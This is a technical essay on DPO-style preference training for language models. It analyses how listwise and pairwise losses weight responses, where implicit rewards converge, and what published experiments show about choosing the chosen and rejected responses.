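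Here μₖ is the scale for places k and k + 1. In the normal baseline, the expected difference in quality is half the difference in score at every place, so the four scales should be about equal despite the selection effect. A smaller μ₁ would mean that a one-point difference in score predicts people's preferences less well at the top of the ranking. About 560 judgements at each end would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 68% agreement at one end and 60% at the other, at the 5% significance level.

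The same design would work for AI judges that give numerical scores. Asking people to rank all five responses would be cheaper, but the stage scales would then reflect both the reward model's errors and people's mistakes at lower ranks. The scales could also fall just because the logit model assumes the wrong error distribution.

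## Mathematical analysis: what DPO-style objectives learn from their pairs

An error in a ranking affects a language model only through the pairs or stages that contain it, and the damage depends on how strongly the loss pushes on the responses involved. These pushes can be calculated exactly for the first training step. The loss also determines the values the implicit rewards would converge to with unlimited data.

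### The first training step

Let d be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is −log σ(d), and its slope with respect to d is −σ(−d). The reference model is fixed, so d changes only through the trained model's log-probabilities. A step of gradient descent therefore moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(−d) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

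where ∇ log π(y) is the change in parameters that raises the log-probability of y fastest. When training starts, σ(−d) is 1/2 for every pair, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes in its own derivation.

Each response's weight is therefore β(wins − losses)/2. With all six pairs from the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, the weights of A, B, C and D are in the ratio 3 : 1 : −1 : −3. With only the best-versus-worst pair, A and D get weights of equal size and opposite sign, and B and C get none.

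For the Plackett–Luce loss, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, prove that a response's weight is the number of stages it wins minus the sum of its chances of winning each stage it takes part in. With equal implicit rewards, those chances are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2:

A: 1 − 1/4 = +0.75

B: 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 = +0.42

C: 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.08

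D: 0 − 1/4 − 1/3 − 1/2 = −1.08

The full ranking pushes hardest on D because D is a candidate at every stage, is never chosen, and has a higher probability of being chosen each time as fewer responses remain. A is removed after being chosen at the first stage, so its weight can never exceed 1. This imbalance grows with the length of the list. For nine responses, the first has a weight of +0.89 and the last −1.83, whereas using all pairs would give them +4 and −4.

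If training uses only the first stage or two, these sums omit the later wins and chances. Yamashita and colleagues show that leaving responses unordered is equivalent to averaging the weights over every compatible ranking, with each ranking counted in proportion to its probability under the current model. With a top-2 ranking, for example, C and D each get −0.58, the average of −0.08 and −1.08.

### What a mistake does to the weights

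If an annotator swaps two neighbouring responses, the responses exchange weights, so the harm depends on the gap between those weights. The table shows how much of the total gap between A and D comes from each pair of neighbours.

| Construction | Between A and B | Between B and C | Between C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Best versus worst | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Best choice only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
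| Top-k, with k = 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Full ranking | 18% | 27% | 55% |

Swapping A and B does the most harm when training uses only the best choice. The weight on A, the best answer, falls from +0.75 to −0.25, so the first step pushes A down as hard as it pushes down the crouton recipe. With the full ranking, A still gets +0.42 and B gets +0.75.

Swapping C and D has no effect on best-choice or top-2 training. With the other three constructions, C takes over the largest downward push.

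A larger mistake at the top is more serious for every construction. If D is ranked first and the others keep their order, D gets the largest upward push in all five. Training on the full ranking or on all pairs still pushes A up, because A beats B and C. Training on best versus worst ignores A, and best-choice training pushes it down.

In a full ranking of K responses, the gap in weight between places k and k + 1 is 1/(K − k). With nine responses, the first training step therefore separates the last two eight times as strongly as the top two. If annotators are least careful at the bottom of the ranking, the Plackett–Luce loss initially separates responses most strongly where the labels are least reliable. If a reward model makes more mistakes among the best responses, the loss initially gives those mistakes relatively little weight.

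### Where the implicit rewards settle

The weights change as the model learns. Suppose A beats D in six of every seven comparisons between them, and the implicit rewards already give A a 6/7 probability of winning. Each pair with A chosen then has a weight of 1/7, and each pair with D chosen has a weight of 6/7. The reward difference between A and D stops changing because six small updates that increase it cancel one large update that decreases it.

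More generally, let p be the share of these pairs in which A is the chosen response. The pushes balance when

p × σ(−d) = (1 − p) × σ(d), which gives d = log [p / (1 − p)]

The difference in implicit reward thus equals the log-odds that A is chosen over D. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) accordingly treats DPO as a method for predicting preferences, with these log-odds as its target. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express the same optimum in terms of probabilities:

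π(A) / π(D) = [πref(A) / πref(D)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

The share p describes the pairs in the training set, which can differ from annotators' preferences. For example, in pairs made from the first and last places of each ranking, the odds of A over D are 27 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. From these pairs alone, DPO would learn a reward difference of 3.3 instead of 1.8. At β = 0.5, the ratio of A's probability to D's would then be about 740 times the reference model's ratio, instead of 36 times.

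With more than two responses, there may be no single set of rewards that matches the log-odds for every pair. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show that, for pairs of independently sampled responses, the general condition is that each response's average win rate equals the rate its implicit reward predicts. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the same rewards satisfy this condition however often each response is sampled. Otherwise, the rewards that satisfy it depend on which pairs are common.

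Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each at odds of 2 to 1. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two odds would imply 4 to 1 for A over C. A model trained only on neighbouring pairs would learn 4 to 1 for A over C, one trained mostly on A against C would learn about 2 to 1, and one trained on equal numbers of all three pairs would learn about 2.6 to 1. Training on all pairs can therefore give different rewards from training on neighbours, even without labelling errors.

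### When the model cannot fit every reward

The parameters of a real language model each affect many responses, so training can't set the reward for each response separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then finds the closest fit the model can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It can't raise the first response's probability relative to the third's without lowering the probability of the second, which is the best. If most of the data compare the first with the third, DPO raises θ, and the best response becomes less probable, even though the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

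With β = 1, the average true reward starts at 2. Training only on the first response against the third reduces it to about 1.85, while training on equal numbers of all three pairs raises it to about 2.17. A large language model is far more flexible than the model in this example, but the example shows that pair construction can change which response a model favours, not only how strongly.

### When one response always wins

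A fixed reward model orders the same two responses the same way every time, so p is 1, the log-odds are infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the reward difference d grows. Increasing β changes how far the probabilities must move to produce a given reward difference, but still no finite difference minimises the loss.

Human labels cause the same problem when each pair appears in the data only once, because the observed share of votes for each response is then 0 or 1. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against treating one person's vote as a unanimous preference. Estimating the true odds requires more votes or a model that generalises from similar pairs on which people disagreed.

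In practice, the difference stays finite mainly because training slows down and then stops. At d = 5, the weight σ(−d) is only 0.007. If d could change freely at a constant learning rate, reaching 10 would take about 145 times as many steps as reaching 5. Developers also train for only a few passes over the data (Haldar and colleagues used one), usually with a falling learning rate. Shared parameters also limit d, because raising it for one pair may lower it for others. The size of the learned reward difference therefore partly reflects the training schedule and isn't a clean measure of how much better one response is.

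Other objectives have a finite optimum. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Chen, He and colleagues analyse, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a fixed target. When one of two responses always wins, the optimal difference in implicit reward is 1/2. Wu and colleagues keep the Plackett–Luce loss but give a share ρ of the weight to the worst possible ranking, which lists the responses from lowest to highest current implicit reward. With two responses, the optimal difference is log [(1 − ρ)/ρ]. For ρ = 0.1, this is about 2.2, and the objective behaves as if a tenth of the labels were wrong.

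### How often a response appears as preferred

Haldar and colleagues analyse a family of objectives that don't compare the two responses within each pair. One term raises the implicit reward of a response when it appears as preferred, and a separate term lowers the reward when it appears as dispreferred. One version works like a classifier, with a loss of −log σ(r̂) for a preferred response and −log σ(−r̂) for a dispreferred one. If a response appears with frequency a as preferred and b as dispreferred, its loss is lowest when

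r̂ = log (a/b)

The general theorem replaces the logarithm with another non-decreasing function of a/b, one that depends on the chosen divergence measure between the two groups of responses. The ratio a/b is called the density ratio because, for continuous distributions, it is one probability density divided by another.

Haldar and colleagues let the developer decide how often each place in the ranking supplies the preferred and the dispreferred response. In their own weighting, the chance of picking place i as preferred is proportional to K − i, and the chance of pairing it with a lower place j is proportional to j − i. For four responses this gives:

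| Place | Share of preferred responses | Share of dispreferred responses |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0% |
| Second | 33% | 8% |
| Third | 17% | 28% |
| Fourth | 0% | 64% |

They prove that the optimal rewards never put a worse response above a better one if the ratio of preferred to dispreferred weight never rises from one place to the next down the ranking. This weighting meets the condition, as do using all pairs and using only the best and worst responses.

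The density ratio stays finite because a response's rank depends on which other responses are in its list. A response that is better than 90% of the others ranks first in 73% of lists of four and lower in the rest. Under Haldar and colleagues' weighting, its density ratio is about 16. With equal weight on all pairs, the ratio is the odds of beating a random rival, here 9 to 1.

Pairing the wrong ranks can reverse the learned order even if every ranking is correct. Suppose a developer ranks ten responses and pairs the first with the fifth and the sixth with the tenth. A response better than 60% of its rivals often comes fifth, where it counts as dispreferred. One better than 40% often comes sixth, where it counts as preferred. The ratio of preferred to dispreferred density is about 0.71 for the better response and 1.42 for the worse one, so the worse one gets the higher reward. This reversal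 would not occur with DPO if it could give every response its own reward, because DPO compares each response with the specific one it beat or lost to.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, with the same response appearing in many lists. In a real dataset each response usually appears once, so a response ranked first never appears as dispreferred. Its density ratio is then infinite, as in DPO with a fixed scorer. The guarantee is also weak for the version based on total variation, which pushes the reward towards infinity for every response with a ratio above 1 and towards minus infinity for every response with a ratio below 1. This leaves the order within each group undetermined.

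### Why trained models still misrank responses

Correct implicit rewards don't guarantee that the model is more likely to write the better response, because they measure only the change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to write the long-winded answer B as the concise answer A, and annotators prefer A at odds of 2 to 1. At β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by 2², so B remains five times as likely. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies those odds by 2¹⁰, which makes A about 50 times as likely as B. Haldar and colleagues derive the limit below which β must fall for the model to favour the better response. The limit is the difference in implicit reward divided by the log-odds by which the reference model favours the worse response, or about 0.23 in this example.

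Chen, Malladi and colleagues found in 2024 that most preference-tuned models had learned much less than the optimum allows. Models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO gave the preferred response the higher likelihood for fewer than 60% of pairs in common preference datasets. On one dataset with several votes per pair, four models ranked 53 to 54% of pairs correctly after an adjustment for length. According to the log-odds formula, perfect training would have led them to rank between 73% and 98% correctly at the median of the β values considered.

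They then trained three models with DPO and tracked the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. In the run they describe in detail, a 2.8-billion-parameter model ranked fewer than 10% of these pairs correctly when its validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mainly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

The reference model explains much of this failure. If it gives the rejected response a log-probability that is c higher than the chosen response's, DPO corrects the order only once the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.69 to below 0.31 when c = 10, which is feasible, but to below 0.007 when c = 50. Gaps as large as 50 are plausible for long texts, because their log-probabilities are sums over hundreds of tokens. The pairs that were hardest to learn were also longer.

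Newer models can still rank poorly by likelihood. In Haldar and colleagues' experiments with lists of five, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ordered 48.6% of pairs correctly before training, 52.2% after listwise DPO and 56.6% with the best of their own objectives. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 69.8%, but it already ranked fairly well before training, and its rank correlation with the target order rose only from 0.44 to 0.49 at best. The training set had 1,675 prompts, so larger datasets might produce larger gains.

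A model that ranks answers poorly by likelihood may still write good ones. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's) rose together early in training. Once the model had moved far from its reference model, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### The influence of the rejected response

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that driving the rejected response's probability to zero minimises the loss whatever happens to the chosen one. In their illustration, the chosen and rejected responses start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. If these fall to 0.2 and 0.001, the implicit reward difference still rises by 3.9β.

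Cho and colleagues also argue that the rejected response dominates because the loss gradient with respect to its probability contains the factor 1/π(rejected), which grows without limit as that probability shrinks. This argument is less convincing because training changes probabilities only through the model's parameters. The factor cancels in the parameter gradient, which gives ∇ log π(chosen) and ∇ log π(rejected) the same weight.

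A better explanation is that the two responses share parameters. If every response had its own adjustable logit, a DPO step on a single pair would always raise the chosen response's probability. In a real model, the step also changes the chosen response through its overlap with the rejected one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) separates these effects. Write g for the gradient of a response's log-probability. For a small step, the changes are proportional to

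chosen: |g(chosen)|² − g(chosen) · g(rejected)

rejected: g(chosen) · g(rejected) − |g(rejected)|²

Suppose the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses have lengths of 1 and 2, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. The chosen response then changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. Both fall, but the rejected response falls much faster.

Cho and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of a preference dataset for 100 passes. The combined probability of the two responses also fell, so other responses became more probable. Training for that many passes exaggerates the effect, but it also appears in shorter training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first pass became even less probable in each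 of the next three. With a modified loss that pulls such responses back towards the reference model, the figure was 4.21%.

Whether this is harmful depends on which responses gain the lost probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites work by Razin and colleagues showing that the effect is catastrophic only if probability moves to responses with the opposite meaning. It also cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that pushing down rejected responses concentrates probability on the tokens already most likely. In its own experiment, an additional loss term kept the implicit reward of chosen responses close to zero while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2, so nearly all of the learned difference came from making rejected responses less likely.

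Cho and colleagues' remedy, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. Once the trained model's probability contributes little to the mixture, lowering it further barely reduces the loss. They prove that, with an equal mixture and a single training pair, the chosen response keeps at least half of its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 on an instruction-following test, compared with 72.7 for DPO, but they ran each configuration only once.

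These analyses mostly concern one pair per prompt. In a ranking of four, the last response receives 75% of the initial downward push when the loss uses all pairs, and 93% with the Plackett–Luce loss. If strong pushes on rejected responses cause the side effects, how the loss treats the last response could matter even when everyone agrees that it belongs last.

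## Training experiments on which two responses to pair

The recipe in *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice by pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of four responses. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to safety prompts from 1 to 5. The thresholds for these prompts were looser than those for helpfulness, requiring the best response to score above 3 and beat the worst by at least 1 point. If several responses tied for the lowest score, up to two were used as rejected responses. The smaller model's own responses yielded 154,561 pairs, and the larger model's yielded 144,131.

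The threshold for the top score keeps poor answers from being chosen, and the threshold for the gap removes near-ties. Other researchers have tested how much each threshold matters and whether the rejected response should be the worst one available.

### Best versus worst in longer lists

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested pairing the best response with the worst, using up to 400 responses per prompt. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, which they first fine-tuned on example conversations, and the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of both. Each model responded to prompts from UltraFeedback, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the responses.

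The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which a judge compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model. GPT-4 Turbo is the standard judge and the standard reference model. The win rates below are length-controlled to correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Model | Before DPO | Best versus worst of 2 | Best versus worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
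| Llama 3, base | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral, base | 6.9% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3, instruct | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% |
| Mistral, instruct | 17.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% |

Sampling more than five responses did not steadily improve results. The instruction-tuned Llama model reached 46.9% with 20 responses but fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The base Mistral model also got worse, its instruction-tuned version improved slightly before declining, and the base Llama model's results fluctuated.

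To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of their scores. They picked the responses closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, along with the lowest and the highest. Seven positions make 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each model, 84 in all. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ most often gave the best results. It gave the instruction-tuned Llama model a win rate of 48.2%, compared with 34.6% for pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ. No pairing made any model worse than it had been before DPO.

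They then repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 responses per prompt for the instruction-tuned Llama model. Within each column of win rates below, the chosen response stays the same and only the rejected one changes. The last column shows how often the pair would be in the wrong order, calculated as explained below.

| Rejected response | Win rate, highest score chosen | Win rate, μ + 2σ chosen | Expected wrong labels, highest score chosen |
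|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% | 0.001% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% | 0.02% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% | 0.2% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% | 2% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% | 8% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – | 25% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should lie at μ − 2σ, but the data support a less precise rule. With 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of almost 2 points, so the first column doesn't distinguish μ − 2σ from μ − σ or μ. The much larger drop at the lowest score is unlikely to be due to chance. If the scores are normally distributed, only about nine of the 400 responses lie below μ − 2σ, so rejecting roughly the tenth-worst response instead of the worst raised the win rate by 7 points.

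For longer lists, they recommend choosing the best of all n responses and rejecting the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. In a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but that is still in the range where the exact position makes little difference. Under this rule, all four models improved as n grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in the instruction-tuned Llama model between 100 and 200. When a Skywork reward model scored the responses, results also improved before levelling off.

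The extra sampling brings only a modest benefit. With 400 responses and the rejected one at μ − 2σ, the win rate was 49.1%. Pairing the best and worst of five responses had given the same Llama model a win rate of 45.2% in Xiao and colleagues' own run and 48.2% in earlier work by other researchers. The new rule therefore mainly prevents long lists from harming training. In a list of four, as used for LLM-jp-4, the lowest score averages about one standard deviation below the mean, so these results give no reason to avoid using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

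### Wrong scores or easy comparisons?

The lowest-scored of 400 responses could work poorly as the rejected response, either because its score is wrong or because the comparison is too easy to teach the model much.

The last column of the table tests the first explanation, under the earlier baseline's assumption that score errors are normally distributed with the same variance as true quality. The lowest-scoring response then looks worse than it is, because it was selected for its low score, but it would actually be better than the highest-scoring response in only about 1 in 75,000 pairs. Wrong labels become common only when the rejected response also ranks near the top, and there they may explain part of the drop in win rate.

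Real score errors may have longer tails. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for deciding when to stop sampling, found that reward scores sometimes include extreme low outliers. But if the lowest scores were pure error, the lowest-scoring response would be an ordinary response picked more or less at random, and rejecting an average response worked well, with a win rate of 48.2%. Random scoring errors are therefore not enough to explain the drop to 42.0%.

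A consistent mistake in ArmoRM's scores could explain it. If ArmoRM gave its lowest scores to answers that ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, for example, DPO would teach the model not to ask. Xiao and colleagues didn't rule this out, because they didn't have people judge the lowest-scoring responses, and their experiment with the Skywork reward model tested only the new rule, not pairing the best and worst responses from long lists.

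The training loss supports the second explanation. Across six datasets that used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, the loss fell furthest when the lowest-scoring response was the rejected one. It barely fell when the rejected response was at μ + 2σ, which suggests that the model couldn't distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

Xiao and colleagues explain the low loss by the size of the score gap. For a large number of responses n, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is roughly

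2σ × √(2 log n)

They argue that as this gap grows, the loss approaches zero and the pair provides little learning signal. But the DPO loss is computed from the model's implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores, so the signal fades only when the model has learned to separate the two responses. It apparently learns this fastest for the most extreme pairs.

Easy pairs could still be harmful in practice. The worst of 400 answers may be in the wrong language or repeat one sentence over and over, and a model can learn to avoid such failures without learning what makes a good answer better than an average one. Training the model strongly against unusual text may also have side effects on other responses. This explanation fits the results better than random scoring errors do, but the training loss doesn't show whether a comparison is just easy or teaches the model to avoid a harmless feature.

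### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the rejected response matters much less than the chosen one. They trained Tulu 3 SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2. Each prompt had five responses of differing quality, mostly from sources other than the model being trained. The researchers scored the responses with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. All results are averages of three runs.

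The first four rows below have the same chosen response, and the first row and the last three have the same rejected response. The win rates are again length-controlled and come from AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7% before DPO.

| Chosen and rejected | Average scores, UltraFeedback | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, worst | −0.9, −8.5 | 36.5% | 20.9% |
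| Best, low | −0.9, −4.9 | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best, medium | −0.9, −4.2 | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best, high | −0.9, −3.2 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High, worst | −3.2, −8.5 | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium, worst | −4.2, −8.5 | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low, worst | −4.9, −8.5 | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, raising the average score of the chosen response by 4.0 points added 10.7 points to the win rate. Lowering the average score of the rejected response by 5.3 points added only 2.9. Per point of score, changing the chosen response therefore affected the win rate about five times as much.

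The choice of rejected response still made some difference. Using the worst one gave the highest win rate on both datasets, and on UltraFeedback it also gave the best results on three of the four other benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the results of Xiao and colleagues, because the worst of five responses is much less extreme than the worst of 400.

Changing only one response in a pair also changes the score gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the response's own score. When they changed both responses and kept the average gap at about 3.5, raising the chosen response's average score from −5.2 to −3.0 added 8.7 percentage points to the win rate. With a gap of about 1.4, raising that score from −6.6 to −3.6 added 7.1 percentage points.

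They also kept the chosen responses the same and replaced the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points added 1.4 points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. In another comparison, wider gaps added 3.0 and 4.6 points, but the datasets with wider gaps also had better chosen responses.

Training without any rejected responses produced similar results on the larger dataset, UltraFeedback. Supervised fine-tuning, which makes the best responses more probable, reached 35.8%, compared with 36.5% for DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses. The difference was larger on Open Assistant 2, where supervised fine-tuning reached 18.7% and DPO reached 20.9%.

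### Does DPO have a quality ceiling?

Pan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let w(y) be the probability that response y appears as the chosen response and l(y) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, DPO's optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x) × [w(y) / l(y)]^(1/β)

The implicit reward is then log (w/l) plus a constant, where w/l is the same density ratio as in Haldar and colleagues' analysis. The independence assumption doesn't hold exactly for pairs from one ranking, because both responses come from the same list.

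In the formula, doubling l for a response has the same effect as halving w. Pan and colleagues argue that worse rejected responses mainly change l where w is already small. If a type of bad answer makes up 1% of chosen responses and its share of rejected responses rises from 10% to 30%, the ratio w/l falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. The model learns to avoid such answers in both cases, and the relative probabilities of the good answers may hardly change.

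They also argue that the chosen responses limit how good the trained model can become. With β = 1 and rejected responses drawn from the reference model, the optimum is exactly the distribution of chosen responses. But their experiments used β = 0.1, which raises the ratio w/l to the tenth power. Suppose good answers make up half of the reference model's responses, half of the rejected ones and two thirds of the chosen ones. The ratio is then twice as high for good answers as for bad ones, so the optimum favours good answers by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. The trained model's answers would be far better on average than the chosen responses. Under the formula, however, the model cannot learn to write a type of answer that never appears among the chosen responses.

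A related result explains why DPO can resemble supervised fine-tuning. When the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones always come from the model's current output, the pushes on the rejected responses cancel out at first, because the average of ∇ log π(y) over a model's own responses is zero. The remaining terms push the model towards the chosen responses and, as training proceeds, pull it back towards the reference model. In experiments, this version of DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback and 19.0% on Open Assistant 2, close to the results of supervised fine-tuning.

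Better chosen responses may have helped unusually much in these experiments because many responses came from other models and could teach the model to do things it didn't already do. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, every response came from the model being trained. The source of a response can matter as much as its score. When Pan and colleagues used the model's own best response out of eight in 10% of the pairs, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, more than it changed when they varied the quality of the rejected response.

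### Rejecting a random response

Pan and colleagues support their argument by citing *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) as finding that rejecting a random response works about as well as rejecting the worst. But *RS-DPO* reports that rejecting the worst was consistently better. It used a reward model to rank k responses from the model being trained and always used the best as the chosen response. The rejected response was either the worst or one picked at random from the remaining k − 1. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, the model trained with random rejected responses did no better than the model from before preference training.

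Khaki and colleagues suggest that rejecting a random response makes training noisy because that response is sometimes good. In a list of five, the random response is the second-best a quarter of the time. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by rejecting a response at μ, because such a response is reliably average. Their good results therefore don't show that a random response works equally well in short lists.

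Choosing the rejected response at random avoids the bias that comes from pairing the first-ranked response with the last-ranked one under the Plackett–Luce model. This advantage disappears with a fixed reward model because the rankings never vary.

### Two kinds of gap

The advice to seek large gaps seems to conflict with the method in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025), which keeps the 10% of existing pairs with the smallest gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses. The implicit rewards come from a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, which is separate from the model to be trained on the selected pairs. The gap is signed, so the method first keeps pairs in which the separate model gives the rejected response the higher implicit reward.

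They trained the same Tulu 3 model as Pan and colleagues and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge. Before DPO, the model scored 2.6% in this evaluation and 12.7% in Pan and colleagues', so the win rates in the two studies aren't comparable.

| Dataset | All pairs in the dataset | Random 10% | 10% with smallest implicit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
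| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

The selected pairs matched or beat the full dataset, but so did a random tenth of the Skywork data. The gain over random selection was about 1 point on each dataset, which is small for a test with 805 questions, although all four results were in the same direction. SDPO, a rival method that favours pairs with large margins, never beat random selection. These comparisons keep the number of pairs equal, but they change the prompts as well as both responses, so they don't isolate the effect of the gap.

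Some of the gain may also come from length, because the selected responses were longer than average. In a separate test, Qi and colleagues trained reward models on subsets of the Skywork data and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Accuracy was 71.9% with random selection, 73.0% with the longest pairs, and 75.9% with pairs selected by implicit gap. Length could therefore account for about a quarter of the advantage over random selection. All three subsets did worse than the full dataset (78.1%), and selection by implicit gap did especially badly on reasoning, where accuracy was 61.4% instead of 83.5%.

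Qi and colleagues justify their method on the grounds that DPO gives more weight to pairs with a small implicit reward gap. But that weight depends on the gap in the model being trained, which starts at zero for every pair. A gap measured with another model helps only if it predicts which pairs will be hard for the new model. Some evidence suggests that it does, since Skywork data selected using three different pairs of models led to similar RewardBench accuracies, between 74.9% and 75.9%.

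A large score gap and a small implicit gap are compatible because they measure different things. The first suggests that the label is correct, while the second suggests that the model hasn't yet learned the distinction:

| | Small or negative implicit gap | Large positive implicit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large score gap | Label probably correct, distinction not yet learned | Label probably correct, little left to learn |
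| Small score gap | Near-tie or possible wrong label | Model already confident about a doubtful label |

In the bread example, a judge might score the concise explanation A at 9, the half-right explanation C at 4 and the crouton recipe D at 3, so A has a large score gap over both C and D. But a model may already avoid answering a question with a recipe, while treating C as almost as plausible as A. The pair A and C would then have the smaller implicit gap, and the model would learn more from it than from A and D.

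The score gap and the implicit gap also tend to grow together. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the pairs with the largest score gaps had the lowest training loss, which means the model had learned large implicit gaps for them. Beyond some point, therefore, a wider score gap makes the pair easier but adds little certainty about the label. Selecting only by a small implicit gap risks selecting mislabeled pairs, because a negative gap can mean that either the model or the label is wrong. A developer could use the score gap to remove doubtful labels and the implicit gap to find the hard pairs among the rest. The implicit gaps would need updating during training, since a pair that is hard at the start may be easy a few hundred steps later.

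## Training experiments on how much of the ranking to use

Training on one pair from each list ignores the order of the other responses. Tang and Feng (ICLR 2026) tested whether a language model learns more from the best choice, a top-k ranking or the full ranking. Before training the model, they had it write five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters then ranked the responses. For pairwise training they kept the best and the worst, and for the other versions they cut the ranking to the required length.

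### Two kinds of loss

The first loss in Tang and Feng's experiments, the multinomial logit, keeps only the first k stages of the Plackett–Luce loss. When it includes every stage, it is the listwise DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived.

The second loss comes from a Mallows-type model, which assumes that there is one correct ranking and that people deviate from it at random. The chance of choosing a response depends only on its place in the correct ranking of the responses being compared, and each place further down multiplies that chance by φ, a number between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, annotators would pick the four bread answers as best with probabilities of 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. In a pair, the better response wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), or 2/3, however much better it is, so A would beat D as often as it beats B.

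For a best choice, the resulting loss counts how many responses have a higher implicit reward than the chosen one. A count changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so Tang and Feng replace it with a smooth version. If A is the chosen response:

Loss = −log φ × [σ(r̂(B) − r̂(A)) + σ(r̂(C) − r̂(A)) + σ(r̂(D) − r̂(A))]

They estimate φ for each prompt from how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, so that prompts with more predictable answers count more.

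The Mallows-type loss weights mistakes differently from DPO. If the rejected response's implicit reward is 5 higher than the chosen one's, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.993, almost the maximum. The Mallows-type loss gives it 0.007, compared with 0.25 when the rewards are equal. Pairs that the model orders very differently from the label therefore have little effect on training, which limits the harm from wrong labels but also slows the correction of serious mistakes.

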